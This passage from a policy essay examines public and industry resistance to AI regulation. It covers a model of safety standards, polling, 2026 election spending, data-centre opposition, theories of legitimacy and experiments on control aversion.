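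| Rule (equal revenue split) | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A drop of 0.01 is tiny, but under the same formulas a minimum of 0.4 would lower safety to 0.4. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version, some weak standard on the specialist makes the product less safe whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. A standard at or above the safety level the companies would have reached without a rule cannot do this. The effect is smaller when the specialist keeps most of the revenue.

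The outcome in the last row of the table is better for everyone, but the companies can't reach it by themselves. Once the developer has paid for a level of 0.5, the specialist earns more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it promised. A rule that binds both makes the promise credible, so a developer might want regulation to hold its business partners to a bargain, even if it has no wish to shut out competitors. The middle row shows that the developer also gains from a rule that binds only its partners. So when a developer calls for regulation, it matters a good deal whom the rule would bind.

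The model assumes that customers pay for safety, that penalties are strict enough to make everyone comply, and that the specialist can do any safety work the developer leaves undone. The last assumption is doubtful for the most serious risks. A hospital that adapts a chatbot can test its medical advice, but it can hardly remove the model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen. The regulator is also not a player in the model, and nobody lobbies against the rule or repeals it, so the model can't show whether rules provoke backlash. It is still relevant to the advice to start small. The invented figures for the overreach view gave a narrow rule 4 units of protection a year, but a narrow rule on the wrong companies could reduce safety, in which case lasting longer would be no advantage.

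### What people say they want

Americans consistently tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in 2026 whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65% said too little, including 53% of Republicans, and 8% said too much. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reported that 58% of a nationally representative sample, including 54% of Republicans, favoured strict government regulation. In Verasight's July 2026 survey, 80% supported a federal power to block risky systems, similar to the power over releases that Amodei now wants governments to have. In a British survey of nearly 3,000 adults, cited by the blog Artificial Futures, 85% wanted stronger laws and 10% were confident in voluntary guidelines.

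In a University of Maryland survey, 79% of adults backed government certification of AI systems even after hearing arguments against regulation, so their support didn't depend on hearing only one side. RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that the university surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Between 59% and 69% agreed with arguments against regulation, such as the danger of stifling innovation, and between 77% and 84% agreed with arguments for preventing harm in advance. Many must have found both persuasive.

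Polls funded by interested parties need more careful reading. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. A June 2025 poll for TechNet, an industry group, found that voters preferred a national framework to state rules and worried that China would overtake the United States. The two results don't conflict, because the sponsors asked different questions.

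Public support for more control also leaves open who should exercise it. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which eight in ten wanted a careful approach. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president. But only 16% of the 1,007 likely voters in the AI Policy Institute survey would bar states from regulating AI, as supporters of full federal pre-emption want.

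The polls are less reliable on who is worried. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. But younger people were more negative in an October 2026 poll for ABC and the Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, where 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older. The polls asked different questions, but the reversal is still a reason not to rely heavily on results for any subgroup.

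### How much they care, and what they would give up

People can favour a rule without thinking about it much. In a New York Times and Siena poll from October 2026, fewer than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Gallup ranked the subject tenth of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. Yet *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May poll of registered voters in which 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% called it very urgent.

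These figures are compatible because people call AI urgent when asked about it on its own, but put it near the bottom when ranking it against issues such as the cost of living. This pattern fits the organised-interests view very well. Most people want more control, but few will punish a politician for failing to provide it, so a small group that cares a great deal can prevail.

Polls about trade-offs are harder to interpret. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of respondents, including 79% of Republicans, said the federal government should keep safety and data-security rules for AI even if that meant slower progress. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, found that they preferred rules even if America might lose its lead. However, CBS News'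 *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that Americans want to slow AI down but very few want to stop it. Most also think the country must develop AI faster than China, and it isn't obvious how it could do that while slowing down.

Slower progress and a lost lead would hurt the country or AI companies. Many respondents may not see these as losses, since only 29% in the survey by Eichen and colleagues expected AI to make them more productive. The pollster David Byler says in Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025) that someone with an ordinary job loses nothing when the government regulates AI. That explains why the majorities are so large and why they might not hold for every rule. Americans in 1978 were happy for the government to regulate car makers but much less happy to be regulated themselves.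 A higher subscription price or an identity check before using a chatbot would affect respondents directly, and we cannot infer how they would react from the 80% support for rules on developers.

### What the election money bought

Funding for the 2026 elections shows more directly who resists. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (groups that raise money to influence elections), launched in August 2025 to promote a light federal framework in place of state rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts its funding at $125 million, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. On the other side, two former members of Congress founded Public First, a network that supports candidates who want to regulate AI. One arm of it raised $80 million,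 half of it from Anthropic.

*Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes Leading the Future's first two advertisements. The one supporting Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, never mentioned AI and talked about technology investment and beating China. The other attacked Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, and did address regulation, claiming that he would let bureaucrats crush innovation. Later advertisements criticised his past job at the data company Palantir. If the group had thought voters shared its view of AI rules, it would probably have talked about them more, though campaigns of every kind use whatever message works.

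Bores lost his congressional primary in June 2026 by 35% to 39%. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* explains why nobody can tell how the money affected the result. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, but groups favouring AI safety rules spent more than $19 million for him. His opponent, Micah Lasher, had endorsements from the retiring congressman and the governor, along with at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. Bores's chance of winning on a prediction market rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote, so the attacks may have helped him by making him famous. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either side's AI company.

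Both networks could claim success in the November midterms. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled. Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The success rates mainly reflect which candidates each network backed. Leading the Future supported plenty of candidates in safe seats, including many with little record on AI. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws.

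Neither network was very active in races where ordinary voters' opinions of AI might have decided the result. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of federal records, which found that the two had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. The Intercept thinks the industry pulled back once it saw how the public felt. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives a different reason, that Leading the Future thought its money had more effect in primaries. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, Leading the Future and a second committee close to it spent heavily on the Republican Senate candidate, and she lost.

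Campaign spending did not reliably win candidates' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected to the group so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation.

The industry's opponents may still not get the laws they want. A federal bill has to pass both chambers and survive a possible veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that it needs 60 votes in the Senate. An organisation that wants no bill to pass can therefore succeed even if it loses many elections.

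Organised money leads the resistance to AI rules, which fits this view. But the view also assumes a scattered public on the other side, and in 2026 the side calling for stricter rules spent more, with much of its money coming from Anthropic, an AI developer. A legislator who discounts industry lobbying as self-interested has to discount Anthropic's somewhat for the same reason.

### Data centres and resistance to AI itself

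The public can organise when it bears the burden. In November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies depend on, and approved all but one. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives that tally and notes that other trackers count differently. The measures, 21 of them in Ohio, ranged from outright bans to advisory votes. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, cites an NBC exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

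The newsletter Gradient Flow attributes the anger at data centres to how their burdens and benefits are divided. Neighbours live with the noise, the construction and the fear of higher electricity bills, while the benefits go to distant users and companies. Developers made things worse with non-disclosure agreements that stopped local officials from telling residents who was building what. When one small township voted against rezoning land for a data centre, the developer sued and the township settled. Like AI companies organising against safety rules, these residents are resisting a burden that falls mainly on them. The public could also turn against a safety rule if it hurt users the way a data centre hurts its neighbours.

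These protesters are resisting AI itself and want more government control, so their anger isn't evidence that control provokes backlash. It is less clear whether they also want AI safety rules. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its makers. A law on testing models for dangerous capabilities would not address complaints about water or noise.

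Still, there is some connection between opposition to data centres and views on AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in exit polls that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the pollster offered AI standards as an alternative. If that result holds in surveys not run by an advocacy group, roughly a third of the support for a ban comes from people who would settle for regulation. They may have backed a ban because no one had offered them any other way to control AI.

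The elections went roughly as Brookings had predicted, with politicians close to the industry losing to opponents who ran against it. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, had once promised to make his state the centre of AI development. He announced a halt to new data-centre permits during the campaign and still lost. But the economy and corruption mattered more to voters, and Democrats won almost everywhere. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to say they would vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. This makes coincidence less likely, but it does not show that data centres changed anyone's vote.

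### Telling organic resistance from contrived

Patashnik observes that backlashes are rarely wholly spontaneous or wholly contrived, and the data-centre fights fit that pattern well. Gradient Flow argues that the opposition is organic, because foreign attempts to amplify it attracted almost no engagement and many local organisers understood the engineering. Artificial Futures predicts that a political force will spot the anti-AI mood and build a professional movement to demand a ban. Both could be right about different stages. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Democrats united around the issue only about a year before the election, and that several Republicans switched sides abruptly as the anger grew.

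Opposition to AI safety rules could contain the same mixture, and the timing of complaints would help to separate the parts. Complaints from users or small businesses that appear before any paid campaign are hard to attribute to it. Whether the complaints continue after the advertising stops is also informative. Open-ended survey answers help too, since people affected by a rule usually describe what it did to them, as the neighbours of data centres did, while people who have only seen an advertisement tend to repeat its phrases.

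Laws with a size threshold, such as the RAISE Act, offer a further test. If companies below the threshold oppose such a law as strongly as the companies it covers, its immediate cost can't fully explain the opposition. The smaller companies may fear that the law will later apply to them, or believe that the state has no right to make it.

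## The view that authorisation and fair procedure matter more than scope

According to the authorisation view, resistance to a control depends more on who made it, and how, than on how much it covers. A small company that opposes an AI law it is exempt from, for example, may be objecting to who made the law or how it was made.

Suppose a legislature requires a licence for every powerful AI model, with published criteria and a right of appeal. Separately, a minister phones one company and tells it to withdraw a single feature, without giving a reason. The law restricts far more companies and far more of what they do, but if the authorisation view is right, the phone call will cause more resentment.

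### Beetham's three conditions

Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, gives three conditions that power has to meet to be fully legitimate:

1. Its holders acquired it and use it according to established rules.
2. Beliefs that the powerful and their subordinates share can justify those rules.
3. The subordinates, or the most important of them, have shown their consent through actions such as voting, signing a contract or swearing an oath.

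Power can meet each condition more or less fully, and can fail in different ways. An AI regulator that fined a company without the legal power to do so would break the rules. If the law allowed the regulator's staff to own shares in the companies they license, the regulator could follow every rule and its power would still be hard to justify, because few people would believe it served the general interest. If developers had agreed to let the regulator test their models and then all refused, they would be withdrawing consent.

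Beetham's example of weakening justification is the British electoral system, in which the candidate with the most votes in each constituency wins. By 1991, he writes, the results had drifted further and further from each party's share of the vote. People believed in fair representation as much as before, but the system no longer provided it. Beetham thinks its legitimacy was weakening before the public noticed, and that it may have taken an unpopular new tax, the poll tax, to draw attention to the problem. An AI regulator's legitimacy could weaken in the same way if the legislature set it up to be independent but it gradually came to rely on staff lent by the companies it licenses.

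Power can survive without legitimacy, but it then depends on force. The communist governments of Eastern Europe relied on the threat of Soviet invasion, and they collapsed in 1989 after the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made clear that he would not invade. Beetham also gives the example of a teacher whose pupils see no value in education, and who has to spend so much effort keeping order that little is left for teaching. Similarly, an AI rule that companies obey only for fear of fines uses up the regulator's time and stops working when a new government cuts the number of inspectors.

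### Tyler on why people obey

The psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* concludes that legitimacy matters more than fear of punishment as a reason for obeying the law. Tyler (2009), in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, explains that threats work badly because people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment, so the authorities have to keep watching people who are trying to hide. In his own research, belief in the law's legitimacy and moral agreement with the law both predicted compliance better than people's estimate of the risk did.

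Family courts can't secure lasting compliance through threats alone. A judge can order separated parents to share the cost and care of a child, but can't supervise them for the rest of the childhood, and parents often stop following such orders after leaving the courtroom. Tyler (2003), in *Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and the Effective Rule of Law*, argues that people are more likely to keep following a decision over time if they "buy into" it. Tyler says this depends largely on procedural justice, meaning whether the authority hears them, stays neutral, gives reasons and treats them with respect.

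Authorities also need help that they can't compel. The police rely on residents to report crimes, and an AI regulator would rely on developers to report dangerous model behaviour that no inspector would have found. A developer that sees the regulator as an enemy might hand over every document the law requires and volunteer nothing more.

Most of this evidence concerns individuals dealing with the police and the courts. Prediction also doesn't prove causation, since law-abiding people may be more inclined to think well of the law. A regulator can't just copy a good court's procedures, either. *What Is Procedural Justice?* reports that people's idea of a fair procedure varied with the situation, though not with the kind of person asked. A developer applying for a licence may therefore want a different procedure from a user whose chatbot has stopped answering medical questions.

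### Levi on quasi-voluntary compliance

The political scientist Margaret Levi also considers what everyone else is doing. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) calls compliance quasi-voluntary when the law requires it but people comply out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. Someone who could easily hide some cash income but declares it is complying quasi-voluntarily if they trust the government to spend the tax as promised and to pursue people who cheat.

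Levi separates trustworthiness from legitimacy. A trustworthy government keeps its promises, acts fairly and provides services. A legitimate one can also justify its power and policies by widely accepted principles. She predicts that people will behave differently depending on which kind of government they believe they have. The last column of the table applies her predictions to a rule requiring developers to test their models.

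| What people believe about the government | What makes them comply | A developer under a testing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trustworthy nor legitimate | Coercion | Tests only if an inspector is likely to check |
| Trustworthy | Assurance that the government will make others comply | Tests if the regulator also pursues competitors that don't |
| Trustworthy and legitimate | Neither coercion nor assurance | Tests even if a competitor is getting away without testing |

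In Canada during the world wars, English speakers volunteered for the army in high numbers, while French speakers resisted serving. According to Levi, French speakers thought the federal government had broken its promises about bilingual education, and they reasonably feared that officers would give orders only in English. They also believed that the constitution justified conscription only if Canada was invaded. The same government made the same demand of both groups, so the breadth of the demand can't explain why they responded differently. The burden wasn't quite equal, though, because a soldier who can't understand his orders is in more danger.

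### Why a well-aligned system can still lack legitimacy

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri applies this tradition to AI. Abiri distinguishes legitimacy from alignment, which is the work of making AI systems pursue the right objectives safely. Even if a system is perfectly aligned, people can ask who had the right to choose its objectives. Abiri therefore thinks a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full legitimacy crisis.

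Imagine that a city uses an AI system to allocate public housing, and that it identifies the neediest families more accurately than the officials it replaced. A family it turns down can't find out why or appeal the decision. The city council never voted on the criteria, which came from the company that built the system. Making the system even more accurate wouldn't solve any of these problems.

Abiri's main historical evidence is social media. He argues that it greatly widened people's ability to speak and organise, yet the public came to question why a few companies should set the rules for speech, and governments moved to regulate those companies. Many critics also thought the platforms were doing harm, so social media isn't a clear example of a system that worked well but lacked authorisation.

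Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief and credits the definition to Beetham, who rejects it. A survey could show whether an AI regulator met Abiri's definition, but not whether it met all three of Beetham's conditions.

Abiri argues that the law can help in two ways. Thin legality is his term for the form of law: stable, public rules that officials apply consistently. He cites research in China in which legal form alone made people see even online censorship as more legitimate, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Thick legality adds rules that the political community makes for itself, with reasons people can follow and a way to challenge them. Abiri considers thin legality useful but fragile on its own, especially in democracies. He also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation publishes policies and sets up review boards that change very little.

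### What Abiri's principles would require of an AI regulator

Abiri proposes the principles of integration, familiarity and contestation. A national agency that licenses powerful AI models would have to do a lot to satisfy them.

Integration means making the rules where people already expect laws to be made. The legislature would set the agency's purpose, and the agency would write the detailed rules through a public process. The agency would explain plainly how it had weighed competing values, revise the rules on a schedule and answer petitions to change them. It could use an industry-written code, but only under its own supervision.

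Abiri would go further for systems that strongly affect speech, opportunities or legal decisions, and have the public help write the principles that steer the model. Anthropic already trains models on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In Abiri's version, a representative panel of citizens might deliberate over the list, and the public body responsible for it would have to adopt the panel's proposals or justify departing from them.

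Familiarity means people can find the rules, understand them and predict how they will apply. The agency would keep a plain-language rulebook at one permanent address, announce important changes in advance and record what had changed and why. A developer could then tell before training a model whether it would need a licence. Abiri wants regulators to explain themselves in whatever form their own country trusts, such as a court-like written decision or an expert committee's report.

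Contestation means that a decision can be challenged and properly reviewed. If the agency refused a licence, the company would know how to appeal, get an impartial review by a published deadline and receive a remedy if the refusal was wrong. The reviewers would have access to the model when the case depended on it. Patients or job applicants affected by a model would also need a way to challenge it. The agency would publish the results of appeals and any resulting rule changes.

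These three principles don't limit how much the agency controls. It could require a licence for every model in the country and still satisfy them, and having only one modest power wouldn't prevent a regulator from violating them all. Amodei's advice to intervene surgically is about how much to regulate, so a government could follow either man's advice or both.

### Fair procedure can protect a bad rule

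The agency could follow a fair procedure, consulting widely, explaining itself and hearing appeals, and still make a bad rule because it relies on a safety test that misses the most dangerous thing a model can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar point to the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a state can be normatively legitimate because it imposes its social order in an appropriate way, even if that order is unjust.

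Public acceptance might make a bad rule more dangerous. Tyler quotes a warning from Kelman and Hamilton that when an authority authorises an action, people may stop judging for themselves whether it is right. An engineer with doubts about a model could easily drop them once the agency has approved it.

Supporters of the authorisation view can reply that a right of challenge helps people discover bad rules. Outside researchers could show that the test was faulty, and the agency would have to answer them. But this works only if someone outside the agency can see the fault. The view explains why people accept a rule, but it takes technical evidence to tell whether the rule makes anyone safer.

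### Good results can win acceptance too

In *The Procedure Fetish*, the American law professor Nicholas Bagley (2019) doubts that procedure contributes much to legitimacy. He argues that people accept an agency when they see it as capable, informed, prompt, responsive and fair, and that legally required procedures can make it slower and less capable. His best example is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. It sets its main interest rate without asking for public comments, yet in a 2018 Pew survey 63% of Americans viewed it favourably and 19% unfavourably.

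The Federal Reserve example counts more against elaborate procedure than against authorisation. Congress created the Federal Reserve and gave it its task, so it already has much of what Abiri means by integration. Bagley himself grants that popularity and legitimacy are different.

Another reply, from Levi, is that good services don't reliably produce trust. She describes research in which badly served rural people often trusted their government more than people with fairly good services did, apparently because they expected less. But Levi's *Legitimating beliefs* used data from African countries and found that people's sense of obligation to the tax authorities was linked both to how effective the government was and to how fair they thought it was. Results therefore matter to some extent, though an AI regulator's successes are harder to see than a central bank's.

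### Emergencies and delay

A regulator may not have time for two months of public comment if a newly released model is helping amateurs break into hospital computers. The usual solution is to authorise emergency powers in advance and review their use afterwards. A legislature could let the regulator suspend a model for 30 days on specified grounds, as long as the regulator published its reasons and an independent reviewer examined the case within two weeks. Pennsylvania similarly limits emergency declarations to 21 days.

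This won't help in an emergency that nobody foresaw, and exceptions tend to become routine. When the Federal Reserve changed its reserve rules in 2017 and 2018, it skipped public comment to avoid delaying the change. Bagley points out that the Fed used exactly the same wording both times. A legislature that wants to keep an emergency power exceptional could make it lapse unless legislators renew it.

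Companies also have an incentive to ask for more procedure than they need. The Regulatory Accountability Act, a 2017 bill backed mainly by congressional Republicans, would have required an oral hearing with cross-examination for the most important federal rules. Bagley believes such bills aim to make regulation so laborious that agencies give up. An AI company that requests another round of consultation might want a fairer rule, or it might want to delay the rule so that it can sell its products unregulated for another year.

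Abiri's proposals are open to this kind of abuse. He wants short deadlines and fewer documents, but he also wants the agency to answer petitions and respond to every substantial point in an appeal, and a rich company can raise many such points. Keeping a rule in force while appeals continue would remove much of companies' incentive to delay, but it would be somewhat unfair to those that turn out to be right.

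Bagley also thinks corporations mostly weigh the material risks of breaking a rule and feel little obligation to obey it. If so, legitimacy may matter much less for developers than for users or citizens. Levi's middle case is a partial answer, because a company can comply without feeling obliged if it trusts the regulator to make its competitors comply too. Companies also depend on staff who have moral views, as OpenAI employees showed when they objected to Leading the Future.

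### What would count against the view

Bagley complains that claims about procedure and legitimacy can become "unfalsifiable". If a procedure is useless, its defenders can still say that seeing the agency follow it reassures the public, and by that reasoning a more burdensome procedure would be even more reassuring. To avoid this, supporters of the authorisation view have to define recognised authority and fair procedure before they know how people responded.

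Researchers could compare two AI rules that are equally broad and equally costly, one passed by a legislature after hearings and the other imposed by an official without explanation. If people resist both to the same degree, authorisation doesn't drive resistance. The evidence against the view would be stronger if people regularly resisted broad, well-authorised rules more than narrow, arbitrary ones, or if legislatures repealed both kinds equally quickly.

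The seat-belt interlock counts somewhat against this view. NHTSA was an established federal regulator and its interlock rule applied to all car makers, but Congress still repealed it. Stockholm's road charge, which came with a promised vote, fits the view better.

Companies' complaints are another test of this view. A developer might call the agency's review hasty and arbitrary when it loses, then not object when the same procedure approves its next model. If most complaints about procedure follow that pattern, the companies making them care about the outcome, and a fairer procedure would do little to reduce their resistance.

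## Experiments and surveys on whether control itself causes resistance

A company that fights a safety rule may object to its cost, the people who made it or the way they made it. Real disputes mix these motives, but an experimenter can change only whether one person controls another. Economists call it *control aversion* when people who would have cooperated freely cooperate less because someone is controlling them. If control aversion is common and strong, even a properly authorised rule that costs little to follow will make some people less cooperative.

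### A minimum that made people give less

The best-known experiment is a short game. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired students as "principal" and "agent". The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent decides how many points to hand over, and the experimenters double whatever the principal receives. If the agent gives x points, the payoffs are

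agent's payoff = 120 − x

principal's payoff = 2x

Before the agent decided, the principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum transfer. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group. Each agent said in advance how much they would give in each case.

The average agent gave 23 points when free and 17.5 under a minimum of 10. At those averages, the free agent keeps 97 points and the principal gets 46, while the controlled agent keeps 102.5 and the principal gets 35, which is 11 fewer. A selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled. A principal who expects selfishness should therefore always impose the minimum, which at 10 points earns 20 instead of nothing.

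| Minimum | Average transfer when free | Average transfer under the minimum | Principal's payoff when free | Principal's payoff under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 53.4 | 50.8 |

The lowest minimum did the most damage. This makes sense if there are two kinds of agent. Suppose a share s of them give nothing unless made to, while the rest would give more than the minimum anyway but cut their gift by h points when controlled. Imposing a minimum of m then changes the average transfer by

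change = s × m − (1 − s) × h

Suppose selfish agents give nothing unless required to, and a minimum of 10 points leads generous agents to give 20 points less. The minimum then lowers the average contribution by 5 points if half the agents are selfish, but raises it by 4 if 80% are. Control therefore increases contributions when many people would otherwise contribute nothing, or when the minimum is high enough to make those people contribute much more.

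This complicates the advice to start with light AI rules, because a rule that requires very little could offend developers who were already doing more and gain almost nothing from the others.

Most of the agents who reacted badly said that they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. This suggests that how the principal imposes control matters as well as how much, and some direct evidence supports this. When two players had an informal agreement and the binding minimum applied to both of them, the negative reaction disappeared. The agent still faced a minimum, but a rule that also binds the person imposing it is harder to take as an insult.

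The original result has only partly held up. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran the game with the two lower minimums four more times, with 476 students in all. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but found them usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of imposing a minimum. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

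The same students also filled in the original study's questionnaire about how motivated they would be in imaginary workplaces, and these answers did resemble the original ones. To find out why, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ran the game with another 228 people and paid everyone a flat fee whatever they chose. This time the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed its benefits.

People seem to punish control more readily when they lose nothing by doing so. Survey respondents also lose nothing by saying they would resent a rule, so surveys about hypothetical rules could easily overstate resistance to real ones.

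### The same measure, voluntary or enforced

Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, surveyed 4,799 adults in Germany online between 29 April and 8 May 2020. Stay-at-home orders were in force, masks had just become compulsory, and the country was debating a contact-tracing app. The sample reflected the population by age, gender, education and region, apart from a deliberately large number of East Germans.

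Respondents rated five measures: the app, vaccination, limits on contacts, limits on travel, and masks. For each, they rated from 0 to 4 how far they agreed to adopt it themselves if the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary. They then rated a compulsory version that the government would check. Schmelz counted a person as control-averse on a measure if the second rating was lower.

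Compulsion reduced support most for the app. If the app was voluntary, 36% fully agreed to use it, compared with 18% if it was compulsory. The share who rejected it outright rose from 22% to 41%. Average agreement was also lower under compulsion for vaccination and limits on contacts. Compulsion made no significant difference to average agreement for travel limits and masks, because about as many people preferred the compulsory version as disliked it.

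The share of respondents who were control-averse ranged from 25% for travel limits to 40% for the app. Around half rated both versions the same. Across the five measures, 29% were control-averse on at least three, and 7% on all five.

How much a measure restricts people is a poor guide to how much they resent being forced to comply. Travel limits restrict people far more than a tracing app that runs unnoticed on a phone, yet compulsion put more people off the app than off travel limits. Responses to the app and to vaccination followed a similar pattern. Schmelz thinks this might be because both intrude on privacy, but they also differ from the rest of the measures in other ways.

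Trust in the government and trust in other people had opposite effects. People who distrusted the German government, or doubted that it was telling the truth about the virus, were more control-averse on every measure, but so were people who thought that most others can be trusted. Schmelz suggests that people who trusted others expected their neighbours to cooperate voluntarily, and so took enforcement as a sign that the government distrusted its citizens. The premier of Saxony-Anhalt drew on the same idea when he replaced his state's contact restrictions with recommendations and called the change a sign of trust in the population.

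People who distrusted the government more were also modestly more averse to control. An increase of one standard deviation in distrust was associated with an increase of 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations in control aversion for rules on contacts, travel and masks. An AI regulator that won people's trust could expect somewhat less resentment, but would still face plenty of it.

Thirty years after reunification, people who had lived under East Germany's communist government were less control-averse than West Germans. The gap was wider among those who had been at least 20 when the Berlin Wall came down. So people in one country might resent the same AI rule more than people in another because of what they grew up with, and we can't tell from a German survey how Americans would respond.

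The survey measured how people felt about complying, not whether they would comply. Schmelz says her results don't imply that enforcement would fail, and she cites other German research in which the vast majority said they would obey a mask mandate. She favours some enforcement for masks, travel and contacts, because people have to keep cooperating week after week and can see when others don't. In experiments where several people contribute to a common fund, contributions typically fall from round to round unless the players can punish those who give nothing. But she thinks a compulsory app would meet heavy opposition and be hard to enforce, since people could leave their phones at home.

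Safety testing of AI models is more like wearing a mask than installing an app, because developers have to repeat it for every model and are tempted to stop when a competitor does. Unlike with masks, though, outsiders can't see whether a company has tested properly unless someone lets them look. Schmelz's reasoning would favour enforcing safety testing, if the regulator can inspect it.

Survey answers about Germany's voluntary tracing app closely matched what people did, which is good evidence against the worry that respondents don't act on their answers. Within six weeks of the app's launch in June 2020, people had installed it on about 37% of the phones that could run it, almost exactly the share of respondents who had fully agreed to use it. This only confirms the answers about the voluntary version. Germany never made the app compulsory, so nobody knows whether the 41% who rejected a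 compulsory app would have kept refusing.

### How long the opposition lasted

Lasting opposition threatens a safety measure more than brief annoyance does. In *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, Schmelz and Bowles (2022) surveyed the same 2,018 Germans three times, in spring 2020, autumn 2020 and May 2021.

Only 3.3% of respondents opposed voluntary vaccination all three times they were asked, while 16.5% opposed compulsory vaccination every time. Three-quarters of the latter group had been willing to be vaccinated voluntarily at least once. So roughly one person in eight, a minority large enough to organise, persistently objected to compulsion but was open to the vaccine itself at some point.

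Many more people objected in at least one round, 52.4% to compulsory vaccination and 34.6% to voluntary vaccination. Opposition to voluntary vaccination fell from 20.0% to 18.3% and then 12.4%, while opposition to compulsory vaccination rose from 29.3% to 42.6% and then fell to 31.6%.

Schmelz and Bowles also calculated where opinion would settle if people kept changing their minds at the same rates. Based on the changes between the first two rounds, 56.4% of the population would have ended up opposed to compulsory vaccination, compared with 24.9% based on the next two rounds. They call this a thought experiment rather than a prediction. The difference between the two figures is a reason not to treat one bad poll as proof that a rule can't last.

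Age, education and similar characteristics explained almost nothing about who stayed opposed. For compulsory vaccination, they accounted for 3% of the difference between persistent opponents and everyone else. Adding beliefs and attitudes raised this to 48%. Persistent opponents tended to distrust public institutions, doubt that the vaccines worked and see a mandate as a restriction on freedom. People whose belief in the vaccines grew between the second and third rounds were more likely to drop their opposition.

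The effect of a mandate also depended on timing. Early in 2021 most unvaccinated Germans were willing to be vaccinated, and a mandate risked putting them off. By late July 73% of adults had had at least one dose, the same share that in May had either favoured voluntary vaccination or already been fully vaccinated. Schmelz and Bowles estimate that a mandate at that point would have had little net effect on attitudes. About half of the undecided would have stayed undecided, and the rest would have split almost evenly between opposing and accepting vaccination.

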